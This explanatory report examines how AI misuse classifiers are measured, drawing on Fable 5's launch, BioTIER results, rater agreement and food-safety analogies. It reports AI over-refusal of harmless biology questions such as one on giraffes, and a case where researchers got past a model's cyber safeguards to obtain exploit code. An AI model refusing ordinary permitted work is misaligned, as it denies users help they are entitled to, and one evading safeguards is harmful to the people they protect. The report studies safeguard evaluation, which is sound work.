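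When a classifier flagged a question in Anthropic's own apps, the system sent it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user. This fallback makes a false alarm less harmful, which justifies a lower threshold. If a mistaken fallback does a tenth as much harm as a mistaken refusal, the cut-off probability falls roughly tenfold. Developers who connected their own software to Fable 5 got a refusal by default and had to set up the fallback themselves.

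Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of sessions had no fallback. It also reported that Fable 5 complied with none of an outside partner's harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, but the launch announcement included no comparable figure for biology.

### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin for cybersecurity was much larger in Fable 5 than in any earlier launch. Under the cost rule, flagging these requests makes sense if their probability of harm, though low, is above the cut-off. The margin in Thapa and Chen's threshold for chicken instead guards against false alarms on clean samples.

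The margin also limits the damage when someone finds a way around the classifier. Many workarounds unblock only a narrow kind of request, and if those requests fall within the margin, the user probably gains nothing dangerous.

### Complaints about false alarms

Users soon complained about the blocks. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that some sessions stopped mid-task.

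*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes an independent test with 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions.

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

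Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. Fable 5's classifiers blocked one about natural selection in giraffes and another about how cells use the energy that electrons give up. With only 15 questions per subject, the difference between high-school biology and virology could be due to chance. None of the 45 questions in the last row were flagged, but that rules out only a false-positive rate above about 7%. Still, the results suggest that the classifiers were responding to a question's topic rather than its danger, which matches Anthropic's description of its launch policy.

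Goldman also reports that Anthropic had been secretly weakening Fable 5's answers to some requests about developing advanced AI. The company estimated that this affected 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, it apologised and made these interventions visible. Visible flags also help the company, because users can report a mistaken flag only if they know about it.

### The new cybersecurity classifier

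On June 12 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could do the same and concluded that the request was only borderline and fell within the safety margin.

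Anthropic nevertheless trained a classifier to block this behaviour, and restored access on July 1. The new classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Changing the detector had an effect similar to lowering the threshold, with more catches and more false alarms. The 99% figure measures sensitivity to one technique, not to cyber misuse in general, and the announcement gave no figure for the increase in false alarms.

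Anthropic says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, so blocking it prevented little direct harm. The cost rule makes the extra false alarms easier to justify if the cost of a miss includes another government intervention.

### The August rewrite

The biology classifier's rewritten rules came in early August and permitted more harmless uses. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Users could get help with laboratory results, symptoms and schoolwork far more often, though some false alarms remained on Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, by then Opus 5.

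Anthropic describes the change as both a better classifier and a boundary that lets more requests through. The 85% figure doesn't show how much each contributed, or how many more harmful requests now get through. In the example at the start of this section, raising the threshold alone cut false alarms by 86% and made misses seven times as common. Anthropic said it had verified that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement gave no miss rate.

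Much of the improvement probably came with little loss of safety, because a classifier that blocks questions about giraffes has plenty of room to become more selective. But misses may also have risen modestly, and outsiders could not detect that from the published figures.

### The September changes and verified access

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that cybersecurity safeguards intervened around 60% less often per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of the drop came from a rule change that let users search source code for vulnerabilities, though still not develop exploits. The announcement also calls the 60% a reduction in false positives, but flagging a vulnerability search would have been correct under the June rules.

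Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 adds that the company widened its cybersecurity safety margin because the new model was more capable, yet the safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. Moving the threshold to widen the margin would have increased false positives, so the reduction must have come from a better detector, the new rules or both. The company had found no evidence of a critical-severity way around the safeguards, which is reassuring about the worst failures but doesn't show what share of harmful uses the safeguards missed.

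Anthropic kept the August biology safeguards in Fable 5.1 and offered researchers a separate route. Its Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, gives vetted professionals access to Mythos 5.1 with looser biology safeguards. The first participants had enrolled by September, and Mythos 5.1 was initially open only to US organisations. A similar programme covers cybersecurity, and both programmes also apply to the model's successor, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic had already exempted some users from its classifiers in 2025, after manually checking their organisation's legitimacy, compliance with its policies and information security.

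Verifying users changes the base rate, so the right decision about the same text can differ between users. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful among the public and one in a million among verified researchers, and a given score raises the odds tenfold. The probability of harm is then about one in 1,000 for a member of the public and one in 100,000 for a researcher. With a cut-off of one in 10,001, the company should flag the request from the member of the public and allow the one from the researcher.

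This works only if vetting lowers the base rate. The contractors whose 133 million exchanges Anthropic failed to screen had also been vetted, though much of that vetting was weak. An attacker who stole a researcher's account would get the researcher's higher threshold. Researchers the programme has not yet reached still face the public threshold.

### BioTIER and GPT-5.6 Sol

Anthropic's announcements give little information about misses, so outside tests are valuable. Marshall and colleagues, most of them at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, built BioTIER to measure both misses and false alarms. Fifteen experts wrote its 542 prompts. Models should refuse to answer 398 of them for the general public, of which 249 concern potentially catastrophic information and 149 concern dual-use research that verified scientists may need. The other 144 are harmless, though many are deliberately close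 to dangerous topics.

The researchers ran each prompt ten times on each of 52 models. Unless the provider's filter had already blocked the response, three language models voted on whether it contained the substance of what the prompt requested. Refusal rates on the 398 high-risk prompts ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%, while most models answered more than 98% of the harmless ones.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* adds BioTIER results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which SecureBio tested after the model's limited release in June 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for Beam, another language model, from a November comparison of 13 models.

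| Model | High-risk prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66% | 99% |
| Beam | 64.6% | 97.2% |

OpenAI reported a sensitivity of 94.8% for its GPT-5.6 biology safeguards, compared with SecureBio's 66%. The two tests used different prompts and probably different definitions of what the system should block. Under BioTIER, answering a dual-use question from the public is a miss, even though a company that permits such questions would consider the answer correct.

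We can use the cost rule to compare Sol with Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet's safeguards catch 30 more of every 100 high-risk requests but block 23 more of every 100 harmless ones. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, Sonnet's safeguards are better when more than about one biology request in 13,000 is high-risk, and Sol's are better when fewer are. The break-even rate is probably lower in practice, because ordinary biology questions are easier to recognise as harmless than BioTIER's borderline ones, so Sonnet would block fewer of them. The comparison also treats a miss as equally bad for both models, although a more capable model can give more dangerous help.

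Some developers have improved one score without visibly worsening the other. Within weeks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on high-risk prompts rose by 28 percentage points to 73.5%, while its score on harmless prompts changed by no more than about two points. Nearly all of its refusals now came from a filter outside the model, up from none, which suggests that Google added a detector rather than just making the model more cautious. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that the trade-off is "real but bounded", because most of the wrongly refused prompts were close to the boundary.

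The evidence that detection can improve without more false positives is limited because BioTIER has only 144 harmless prompts. Even if a model answered all of them, that would rule out only a false-positive rate above about 2%. Anthropic's cascade flags 0.05% of live traffic, and a filter could flag twenty times as much, or 1%, without noticeably changing its BioTIER score.

A low refusal rate on legitimate questions can also be misleading, because a model that never refuses would get a perfect score. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes 15 prompts that every model should refuse. They serve as a positive control, like the contaminated sample that Thapa and Chen ran with every test. The other 141 prompts come in groups that keep the same type of task and vary only the biological risk, which makes it easier to tell whether a model responds to the danger or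 to the wording of the request.

### Arguments over broad blocking

The strongest reason for blocking broadly is that a biological attack could be catastrophic and irreversible, while most false alarms are an inconvenience. Anthropic argues that sophisticated actors can present dangerous work as ordinary research, so a classifier that blocks only obvious weapons requests would miss theirs. It says the alternative to a broad block was to delay Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. Anthropic also benefits commercially from an earlier launch, but users outside biology did get the model sooner.

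BioTIER gives this argument some independent support, because narrow safeguards can leave unnoticed gaps. The four models with the highest refusal rates answered many prompts on one dangerous theme, which the researchers do not name for safety reasons. That theme accounted for more than 40% of each model's misses, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt on it. A classifier that blocked biology as a topic would probably have caught more of these prompts, even if its developers had never thought of the theme.

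Critics reply that broad blocking burdens the people most likely to use biology for good. Vaccine developers may have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and Anthropic itself mentions captopril, a blood-pressure drug developed from snake venom. Broad blocking can also miss hazards. In *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on biological research tasks, some routine and some with a concealed hazard. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports significant refusal rates on the routine tasks and explains that an alarming keyword may lead to a refusal while a hazard hidden in a protein file goes unnoticed.

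Critics also point out that a determined user can switch to a less restricted model. DeepSeek-V3.1, which anyone can download, answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 high-risk prompts. SecureBio estimates that downloadable models are about four months behind the best closed ones, and argues that strict safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive alternatives are freely available.

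BioTIER measures whether a model gives a substantive answer, not whether the answer is correct or would help someone build a weapon. A weak model that answers everything may be less dangerous than a strong one that occasionally answers. The case for Fable 5's broad block therefore depends on whether the model can give dangerous help that freely available models cannot. If it can, and SecureBio's estimate of the gap is right, the block delays wide access to that help by a few months. Its benefit shrinks as other models gain the same abilities, but it continues to hinder researchers, so Anthropic would need to keep reviewing the block even if it was right to impose it in June.

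## Who decides that an output is harmful

Measuring a detector's error rate means comparing its results with the right answers, which someone must already know. In food testing, the right answers come from culturing samples. If a technician grows *Salmonella* from a portion of chicken, the chicken contained living *Salmonella*, regardless of who sent the sample or what they meant to do with it. No laboratory test can show that a text is harmful, so AI developers rely on the judgement of people, or of models used in their place, and these judgements often differ.

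### The limits of a culture test

Culture can also miss contamination because, as Banicod and colleagues note, some living bacteria will not grow on a plate. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 portions, of which 100 contain living *Salmonella*, and in 10 of those the cells will not grow. A perfect new test would detect all 100, but if culture were the reference, those 10 would be counted as false positives. The test's apparent false positive rate would be 1.1%, or 10 of the 910 portions that tested negative by culture.

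PCR and some other tests also detect dead cells, which are harder to classify. Detecting them is a false alarm if the question is whether the food can cause an infection. But some bacteria release toxins that survive processing, so food with no living cells can still make people ill.

Scientists can often settle such disputes by testing the sample again with another method, because whether it contains living bacteria doesn't depend on the first test's result. Some sensors, for example, use viruses that bind to living bacteria, and Banicod and colleagues report that these avoid interference from the remains of dead ones.

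### One text, two purposes

Reviewing a text a second time may not settle whether it is harmful. SecureBio points out that methods for making vaccines can also produce dangerous viruses. Someone working on a vaccine and someone working on a weapon could therefore send identical requests, and the right label would depend on a purpose that neither of them stated.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a search of 30 days of activity associated with what the company calls adversarial state institutions. The company found roughly 35 research efforts, and it describes most as ordinary civilian science and some as having notable dual-use potential. McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, attributes "potentially concerning activity" to all 35, which would give a much higher count of positives from the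 same search.

Anthropic also presents five case studies:

| Research | Possible benefit | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus spread better and evade immunity | Vaccines and treatments | Blocked a grant application, but Claude later helped edit research documents |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Early recognition of pandemic strains | Blocked the work on stronger models, so the researcher used two weak ones |
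| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, disable immunity | Weakened viruses | Allowed a complete grant application |
| Designing molecules based on animal venoms | Painkillers and antidepressants | Mostly allowed it |
| Redesigning toxins | Mainly therapies, by the researcher's account | Mostly allowed it |

The users had evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions, and some had hidden other details. The toxin researcher, for instance, asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. But the users were working scientists, and Anthropic writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

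The chikungunya project worried Anthropic partly because the work was to take place at a military research institute. But Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, said he did not know whether the research was meant for weapons, according to Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who read Anthropic's findings before publication, told Volz they were examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Klein did not draw that conclusion, even though his team had investigated the accounts and had far more evidence than a classifier gets from one exchange.

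Even users may not know the purpose of their work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

### What ambiguity does to an error rate

The classifiers obstructed two of the five projects, at least at first, and allowed the other three. If all five were legitimate, the two obstructions were false alarms, but if all five served weapons programmes, the three allowed projects were missed harms. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they can't be used to estimate either error rate. Even in a larger sample, counting errors would require knowing which projects were legitimate.

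Suppose a detector flags 5,000 of a day's 10 million exchanges. Reviewers read all 5,000 and find 100 clearly harmful and 3,000 clearly harmless, but cannot decide on the other 1,900.

| How the company counts the undecided flags | False-positive rate | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| As harmless | 0.049% | 2% |
| As harmful | 0.030% | 40% |

A company that publishes only one of these rows has decided how to classify 1,900 ambiguous exchanges, and readers would not know it. The sensitivity is even less certain because the unflagged traffic also contains ambiguous exchanges, which nobody has counted.

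### How often raters agree

Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, asked two people to read 1,050 prompts with a language model's responses and decide whether each response complied with a malicious intent. The two raters agreed 92.57% of the time.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because most of the responses were harmless. Two raters who each marked 95% of responses harmless at random would agree 90.5% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

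kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Rater A marked 161 responses as harmful and rater B marked 103. With those totals, they would agree on 77.87% by chance, so kappa is (0.9257 − 0.7787) / (1 − 0.7787), or 0.66.

The totals also imply that both raters marked 93 responses as harmful, while A alone marked another 68 and B alone another 10. They therefore agreed on only 54% of the 171 responses that at least one of them considered harmful. Treating one rater as the detector and the other as the reference gives very different error rates, depending on who has which role:

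| Reference | Detector | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | Rater B | 58% | 1.1% |
| Rater B | Rater A | 90% | 7.2% |

The false-positive rate changes more than sixfold, although neither person changed an answer. Both rates are far above the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's cascade flags. Raters would probably disagree less often on ordinary traffic, where harmful responses are much rarer than in this sample.

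Mishra and colleagues then had a model label all 41,944 pairs in their collection. On the sample, the model's labels matched rater A's (kappa 0.83) more closely than rater B's (0.67), so the labels mostly follow A's standard.

The result also depends on whether the label describes the prompt or the response. About 53% of the prompts carried a malicious label from their original datasets, but only 8.5% led any of the seven models tested to respond harmfully. If a detector blocks a malicious prompt that the model would have refused anyway, the block counts as correct under the prompt label but as a false alarm under the response label.

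Raters agree more when the rules and cases are clear. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), raters checked responses against a description of one specific violation, and reached a kappa of 0.76 with each other and 0.71 with a model judge. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports a kappa between GPT-4o and human annotators of 0.71 for harmful instructions but 0.56 for ambiguous prompts. Automated judges built on different definitions agree less. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) finds kappas of 0.47 to 0.66 between three safety classifiers. One of the three flagged far fewer responses about cyberattacks than the others but more about chemical weapons.

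Neither percent agreement nor kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, is enough alone. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a model judge agreed with an expert on 86.8% of responses about mental health, but kappa was only 0.33. Kappa can understate agreement when nearly all the answers fall in one category, which is how *SpecEval* (2025) explains the low kappa values among its raters.

Experts do not always agree either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists use the same instructions to score eight aspects of 360 AI responses to invented messages from people with mental health problems. The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the responses rather than from the raters or chance. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30,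 below the 0.40 that researchers usually consider the minimum. Agreement was worst on suicide and self-harm, where a bad response could do the most damage.

Interviews traced the differences between raters to incompatible clinical approaches, such as putting immediate safety first or keeping the person engaged. Averaging more raters cancels out random mistakes but not differences in approach. The average score from a thousand psychiatrists would be very precise, but it would still depend on how many of them favoured each approach. Three raters are too few to show how common such differences are. A yes-or-no question about weapons might also produce better agreement than scores for conversation quality.

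### When the labels contain more errors than the detector

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 exchanges, of which 1,000 are truly harmful. The detector catches 90% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones. The people who label the test set mistake 5% of the harmful exchanges for harmless and 2% of the harmless ones for harmful, and their mistakes are unrelated to the detector's.

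| | True rate | Rate measured against the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 76% |
| False-positive rate | 0.05% | 0.56% |

The labellers marked 50 harmful exchanges as harmless. The detector correctly flags 45 of them, but each is counted as a false alarm. About four of the 49 apparent false alarms are exchanges that were actually harmless, so the measured false-positive rate is eleven times the true rate. If the true rate doubled, the measured rate would rise only from 0.56% to 0.61%, and the developer would hardly notice the difference.

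Experts could correct much of this by carefully rereading the roughly 324 exchanges on which the detector and the labels disagree, instead of all 10,000. They would still miss any exchange that the detector and the labellers both got wrong. Rereading also helps only if the experts can agree on the answer, as food scientists usually can after another test. Rereading would not settle whether the venom research was meant for painkillers or weapons.

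Labelling errors are an even bigger obstacle on live traffic. On a day with 10 million exchanges, 10 of them harmful, raters who mislabelled one harmless exchange in 1,000 would label about 10,000 of them as harmful. A developer who used those labels to measure a monitor's sensitivity would mostly be measuring how often it flagged the harmless exchanges that raters had mislabelled.

### Scoring against a written policy

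Developers can reply that they do not need to decide what is harmful, because they can write down what they prohibit and count an error only when the detector departs from those rules. Food regulators do much the same. According to Banicod and colleagues, legal limits either forbid a pathogen or set a maximum concentration, so an inspector does not have to prove that a particular packet would make someone ill.

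A provider can also enforce some written rules without knowing the user's purpose. Anthropic banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for using Claude from regions it does not serve, a violation it could establish without knowing what the molecules were for.

*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to write rules that different readers will apply alike. The researchers draft a policy, a language model rewords it, and an automated system labels the same content under both versions. Where the labels differ, the wording may be ambiguous, so the researchers revise the policy and repeat the process until the two sets of labels nearly match. They leave out any rule that requires a reader to infer a writer's intentions. This makes the policies easier to apply consistently, but readers cannot use them to distinguish a vaccine project from a weapons project that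 uses the same words.

O'Herlihy and Català (2026), who work at Reddit, argue in *Escaping the Agreement Trap* that scoring against human labels can make a good detector look bad. They studied a model's decisions about which posts to remove. On a random sample of about 27,000 decisions, the model's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and predictive value, was 45.7% against human moderators' choices. A second model checked whether each decision could follow from the written rules and accepted 92.3% of the decisions. It also accepted about 80% of those that had counted as missed violations.

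The two percentages are not directly comparable because the 92.3% includes harmless posts that the model correctly left alone, which F1 does not count. The checker was also a language model, so the higher figure measures how often one model accepted another's interpretation of the rules.

In 18.3% of the cases the study sampled, the rules could also have supported the opposite decision. In a separate test on about 37,000 decisions, giving the checker more detailed versions of the same rules reduced the share of ambiguous cases by 10.8 percentage points. A company that measures ambiguity separately can tell whether it needs to improve its detector or its rules.

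Even detailed rules leave room for interpretation. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three leading models the full text of OpenAI's published rules for its models and asked them to judge whether responses complied. Any two judges agreed about 70% of the time. The researchers had written the test questions to force a choice between competing values, so agreement on ordinary requests is probably higher. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports that two models applying the social network Bluesky's moderation policy sometimes made different decisions and cited different rules. Two of the researchers compared how the models had applied the policy in these disputes, and preferred the same model in 51% of cases.

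A detector can follow its policy perfectly and still do a poor job of preventing harm. Fable 5's launch policy covered biology as a topic, so blocking a question about giraffes was correct under the policy, though it protected nobody. The venom and toxin projects passed the classifier "by design", in Anthropic's words, because the company built it to keep novices from learning how to make known weapons. Letting the projects through was not an error under that policy, even if the work was dangerous.

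A company can also improve its score by rewriting the policy to match what its detector already does. Food regulators have less freedom to change their limits, because they have to account for evidence about how many bacteria make people ill. AI companies have little comparable evidence about which answers lead to attacks, so a detector's low error rate shows only that it follows the policy.

### The state of validated methods

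Food laboratories can buy tests that independent laboratories have checked against a reference method, but AI companies have no equivalent for their monitors. In a March 2026 report for NIST, Rao and colleagues describe validated methods for monitoring deployed AI as "nascent". The report draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

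Participants described a lack of trusted standards and of high-quality datasets with known correct answers. One said it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". According to the literature, correct labels for deployed systems often arrive late, are expensive or do not exist, and usage records do not reliably show what users intend. These are practitioners' accounts rather than a survey, so they do not show how many companies have each problem.

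Scoring against policy would not close all of these gaps, since participants also said that many organisations do not monitor for violations of their own terms of service. Rao and colleagues found little public information about how developers respond when they detect violations.

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* similarly finds "no agreed way to judge" whether safeguards work in biology. It recommends that companies report results on shared tests for each category of biological risk, along with false-positive rates on harmless prompts. These results would be easier to compare than, for example, OpenAI's and SecureBio's figures for GPT-5.6.

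Someone would still have to label the shared prompts, as experts did for BioTIER's. If the labellers worked independently and published how often they disagreed, readers could tell when a difference between two detectors is smaller than the uncertainty in the labels.

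## Known hazards, unknown hazards and adversaries

A shared set of test prompts can cover only the kinds of harm that its writers thought of. Most food tests have the same limit. A biosensor for *Listeria* can work perfectly and still pass a cheese that contains a deadly toxin, because it binds only *Listeria*. Biosensors and most AI classifiers use targeted detection, which means they test for a hazard specified in advance.

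An anomaly detector learns what normal samples look like and flags whatever departs from them, without specifying the hazard. It might catch the toxin in the cheese, but it might also flag a harmless cheese from a new supplier.

An anomaly detector needs a measure of how far a sample is from normal. With a single measurement, this can be the number of standard deviations from the average. With several measurements, researchers often use the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how the measurements normally vary together:

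distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the sample's list of measurements and μ is the list of average measurements for normal samples. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each measurement varies and how each pair varies together.

Suppose that fat and protein in a dairy's milk have a correlation of 0.9, so that milk with more fat nearly always has more protein. A sample one standard deviation above average on both has a distance of 1.0, which is ordinary. A sample one standard deviation above average on fat and one below on protein has a distance of 4.5. If the measurements follow bell curves, only about one normal sample in 22,000 is that far from average, even though neither measurement is unusual on its own.

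An anomaly detector measures how unusual a sample is, which may have little to do with how dangerous it is. Harmless novelties are usually far more common than new hazards, so most of its alarms are likely to be false.

### Melamine in Chinese milk

On September 9, 2008, a Shanghai newspaper reported that 14 infants had kidney stones after drinking one brand of powdered formula. By December, Chinese authorities had counted 294,000 affected children, of whom 51,900 had been hospitalized and six had died. *The Melamine Incident* (Gossner, Schlundt and colleagues, 2009) traces the illness to milk-collecting stations, where people had diluted raw milk and added melamine, an industrial chemical used in plastics.

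Buyers tested milk for protein, which should have exposed the dilution. But the usual protein test, the Kjeldahl method, measures nitrogen, as Food Quality & Safety's *The Great Melamine Scare* explains. Nitrogen is a good proxy for protein in unadulterated milk because most of the nitrogen in it comes from protein. Melamine is cheap and 67% nitrogen by mass, according to IRGC's *Emerging risks Melamine* (2018).

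Laboratories estimate the protein in milk by multiplying its nitrogen content by 6.38. Melamine is 67% nitrogen by mass, so one gram registers as 0.67 × 6.38 = 4.3 grams of protein. If milk contains 30 grams of protein per litre, mixing nine parts of milk with one part of water lowers this to 27 grams per litre, and adding 0.7 grams of melamine per litre brings the reading back to 30. The highest concentration authorities reported in liquid milk or yogurt was about 0.65 grams per kilogram.

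The milk test measured nitrogen correctly, so a lower detection limit or a smaller measurement error would not have helped it detect the adulteration. Checking the test on unadulterated milk would not have revealed the weakness, because the test fails only when someone adds nitrogen from another source. Unlike *Salmonella*, people who sell adulterated food adapt to tests, and AI users who want to evade classifiers similarly adapt their requests.

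Melamine was a partly known hazard. It had caused kidney failure in pets in South Korea in 2004 and in the United States in 2007, after someone added it to a pet-food ingredient. Even so, 22 Chinese manufacturers were selling contaminated infant formula in 2008. The Sanlu Group, the largest source of reported illness, had received complaints by December 2007 and found melamine in its products in June 2008, but did not tell the local government until August.

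Once authorities knew what to look for, targeted tests found melamine quickly. By the end of January 2009, the World Health Organization had compiled more than 400 positive results in foods including biscuits and eggs. The tests still needed a threshold, because packaging and pesticides leave harmless traces of melamine in food. The most common limits were 1 milligram per kilogram for infant food and 2.5 milligrams per kilogram for other food.

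### Comparing food with authentic samples

An adulterator who can no longer use melamine may try something else. Food scientists have therefore developed non-targeted methods, which check whether a product resembles authentic samples. *Essential terminology and considerations for validation of non-targeted methods* (Nichani, Uhlig and colleagues, 2022) describes how these work. An instrument such as a mass spectrometer records a large set of values from the food, called its fingerprint. A statistical model compares the fingerprint with a reference database and produces a score, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or a no.

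The simplest design, a one-class model, learns only from authentic samples. For olive oil, it would draw a boundary around the fingerprints of genuine oils and flag anything outside. *Toward the Non-Targeted Detection of Adulterated Virgin Olive Oil with Edible Oils* warns that developers who have too few genuine oils may put the boundary in the wrong place. A genuine oil from an unusual harvest might then be flagged.

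A one-class model is also hard to validate. Developers can measure its specificity by testing more genuine oils, but its sensitivity depends on the adulterant. A model that catches all oils diluted with sunflower oil may miss those diluted with hazelnut oil. Nichani and colleagues suggest collecting a second class of likely frauds so that developers can report a sensitivity. But that figure applies only to the frauds they collected, so the method becomes partly targeted again.

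In its guideline on non-targeted methods, the US Pharmacopeia, a standards organisation, calls truly non-targeted methods "largely theoretical". Its example of a well-defined claim specifies the adulterant, sugar syrup, which the method detects in honey at levels above 10% with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

Small samples also make error rates uncertain. Some validation protocols use about 30 samples per class. Even if all 30 genuine samples pass, the true false-positive rate could be almost 10%. Nichani and colleagues recommend using the scores as well as the yes-or-no results. In one of their simulations, all 30 scores fell below the threshold, but several were close to it. Counting errors gave a false-positive rate of 0%, while fitting a bell curve to the scores gave 6%. The second estimate uses more of the information, but it depends on the assumption that the scores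 follow a bell curve.

Laboratories also need reference materials, which are samples with known properties that let them compare results. Few exist for non-targeted methods. Without them, a laboratory may mistake a difference between two instruments for a difference between two foods. *Reference materials for food authentication* says that controlling this problem is essential.

A non-targeted method might have caught the melamine, but only if its database had been built from clean milk. In one study that Gossner and colleagues cite, 93% of 40 Sanlu powders collected from children's homes contained melamine. A model trained on such powders would have treated melamine as normal.

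### Drinking water

Some US water utilities have used anomaly detection continuously. Sensors in the pipes measure general properties such as chlorine, acidity and conductivity, and many contaminants change at least one of these. Software such as CANARY, from Sandia National Laboratories and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), looks for unusual patterns in the readings. According to Electronics Cooling's *Software Protects Water Utilities from Terrorist Attacks and Contaminants* (2011), CANARY groups past readings into clusters and checks whether each new reading is close to one. It uses roughly the last two days of data and does not raise an alarm for a single outlier.

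EPA's *Water Quality Event Detection System Challenge* (2013) describes a trial of CANARY and four other programs. Four utilities provided a year of data from six monitoring stations. The developers trained their programs on the first three months, without knowing what kinds of contamination EPA would use in the test. EPA then simulated 96 contamination events at each station by changing readings in the remaining data as laboratory experiments suggested a contaminant would.

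| Program | Stations tested | Events detected | False alarms per station per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| CANARY | 6 | 70% | 0.92 |
| OptiEDS | 6 | 70% | 1.19 |
| ana::tool | 4 | 45% | 0.12 |
| BlueBox | 3 | 80% | 0.35 |
| Event Monitor | 3 | 77% | 2.41 |

The table can't be used to rank the programs, because they ran at different stations and their developers chose different thresholds. ana::tool's developers seem to have aimed for few alarms, and Event Monitor's for many detections.

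The false alarm rate depended at least as much on the station as on the program. CANARY raised 3.6 false alarms a day at one station with highly variable water, and fewer than 0.4 a day at each of the other five. That station produced two-thirds of the false alarms in the trial, although only three programs ran there. Across all stations, 70% of false alarms came from normal changes in the water, for example when a pump switched on and water arrived from a different source. Another 22% came from faulty sensors.

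About 20% of alerts in the trial were correct. EPA warns against applying this figure elsewhere, because it depends on how many events the researchers simulated.

The data also contained 13 real episodes of unusual water. The programs detected 31% of these, compared with 63% of the simulated events. This gap is a reason to be careful with detection rates from simulations, although 13 episodes are too few for a firm conclusion and they were shorter than the simulated ones. The test may also have understated the programs' performance, because EPA deliberately chose difficult stations and some programs ran without features they would normally use. Utilities might have welcomed some of the "false" alarms, such as those that revealed a broken sensor.

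Cincinnati used CANARY on live data from 15 stations. EPA's *Water Security Initiative* (2014) covers January 2008 to June 2010, when the city had 49 incidents of unusual water but no contamination. CANARY detected 69% of these incidents, and these detections made up 5% of its alerts. Alerts fell from 154 in the first month to 19 in the last as the sensors and software improved.

To estimate how the system would handle an attack, EPA simulated 2,015 contaminations across the city's network. A detectable amount of the contaminant reached a sensor in only 737 of them. CANARY raised an alert in 643 of those, or 87% of the detectable cases but 32% of all the simulations. Most of the contaminations that reached no sensor stayed in isolated parts of the network, so they would have harmed fewer people.

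CANARY detected most of the 17 simulated contaminants more than half of the time, without being set up to look for any of them. However, it missed one of the toxic chemicals every time, even though laboratory tests had shown that the chemical affects the sensors. An anomaly detector can find hazards that nobody specified in advance, but only if they cause a large enough change in something it measures.

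### Unusual prompts and conversations

An AI company can measure how unusual a prompt is using the model's activations or an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a detector that calculates the Mahalanobis distance from a new prompt to the average safe example in its training data and to the average unsafe one. If both distances are above a threshold, the detector flags the prompt as unfamiliar. An ordinary classifier would have to label the same prompt safe or unsafe, even if it resembled nothing in the training data.

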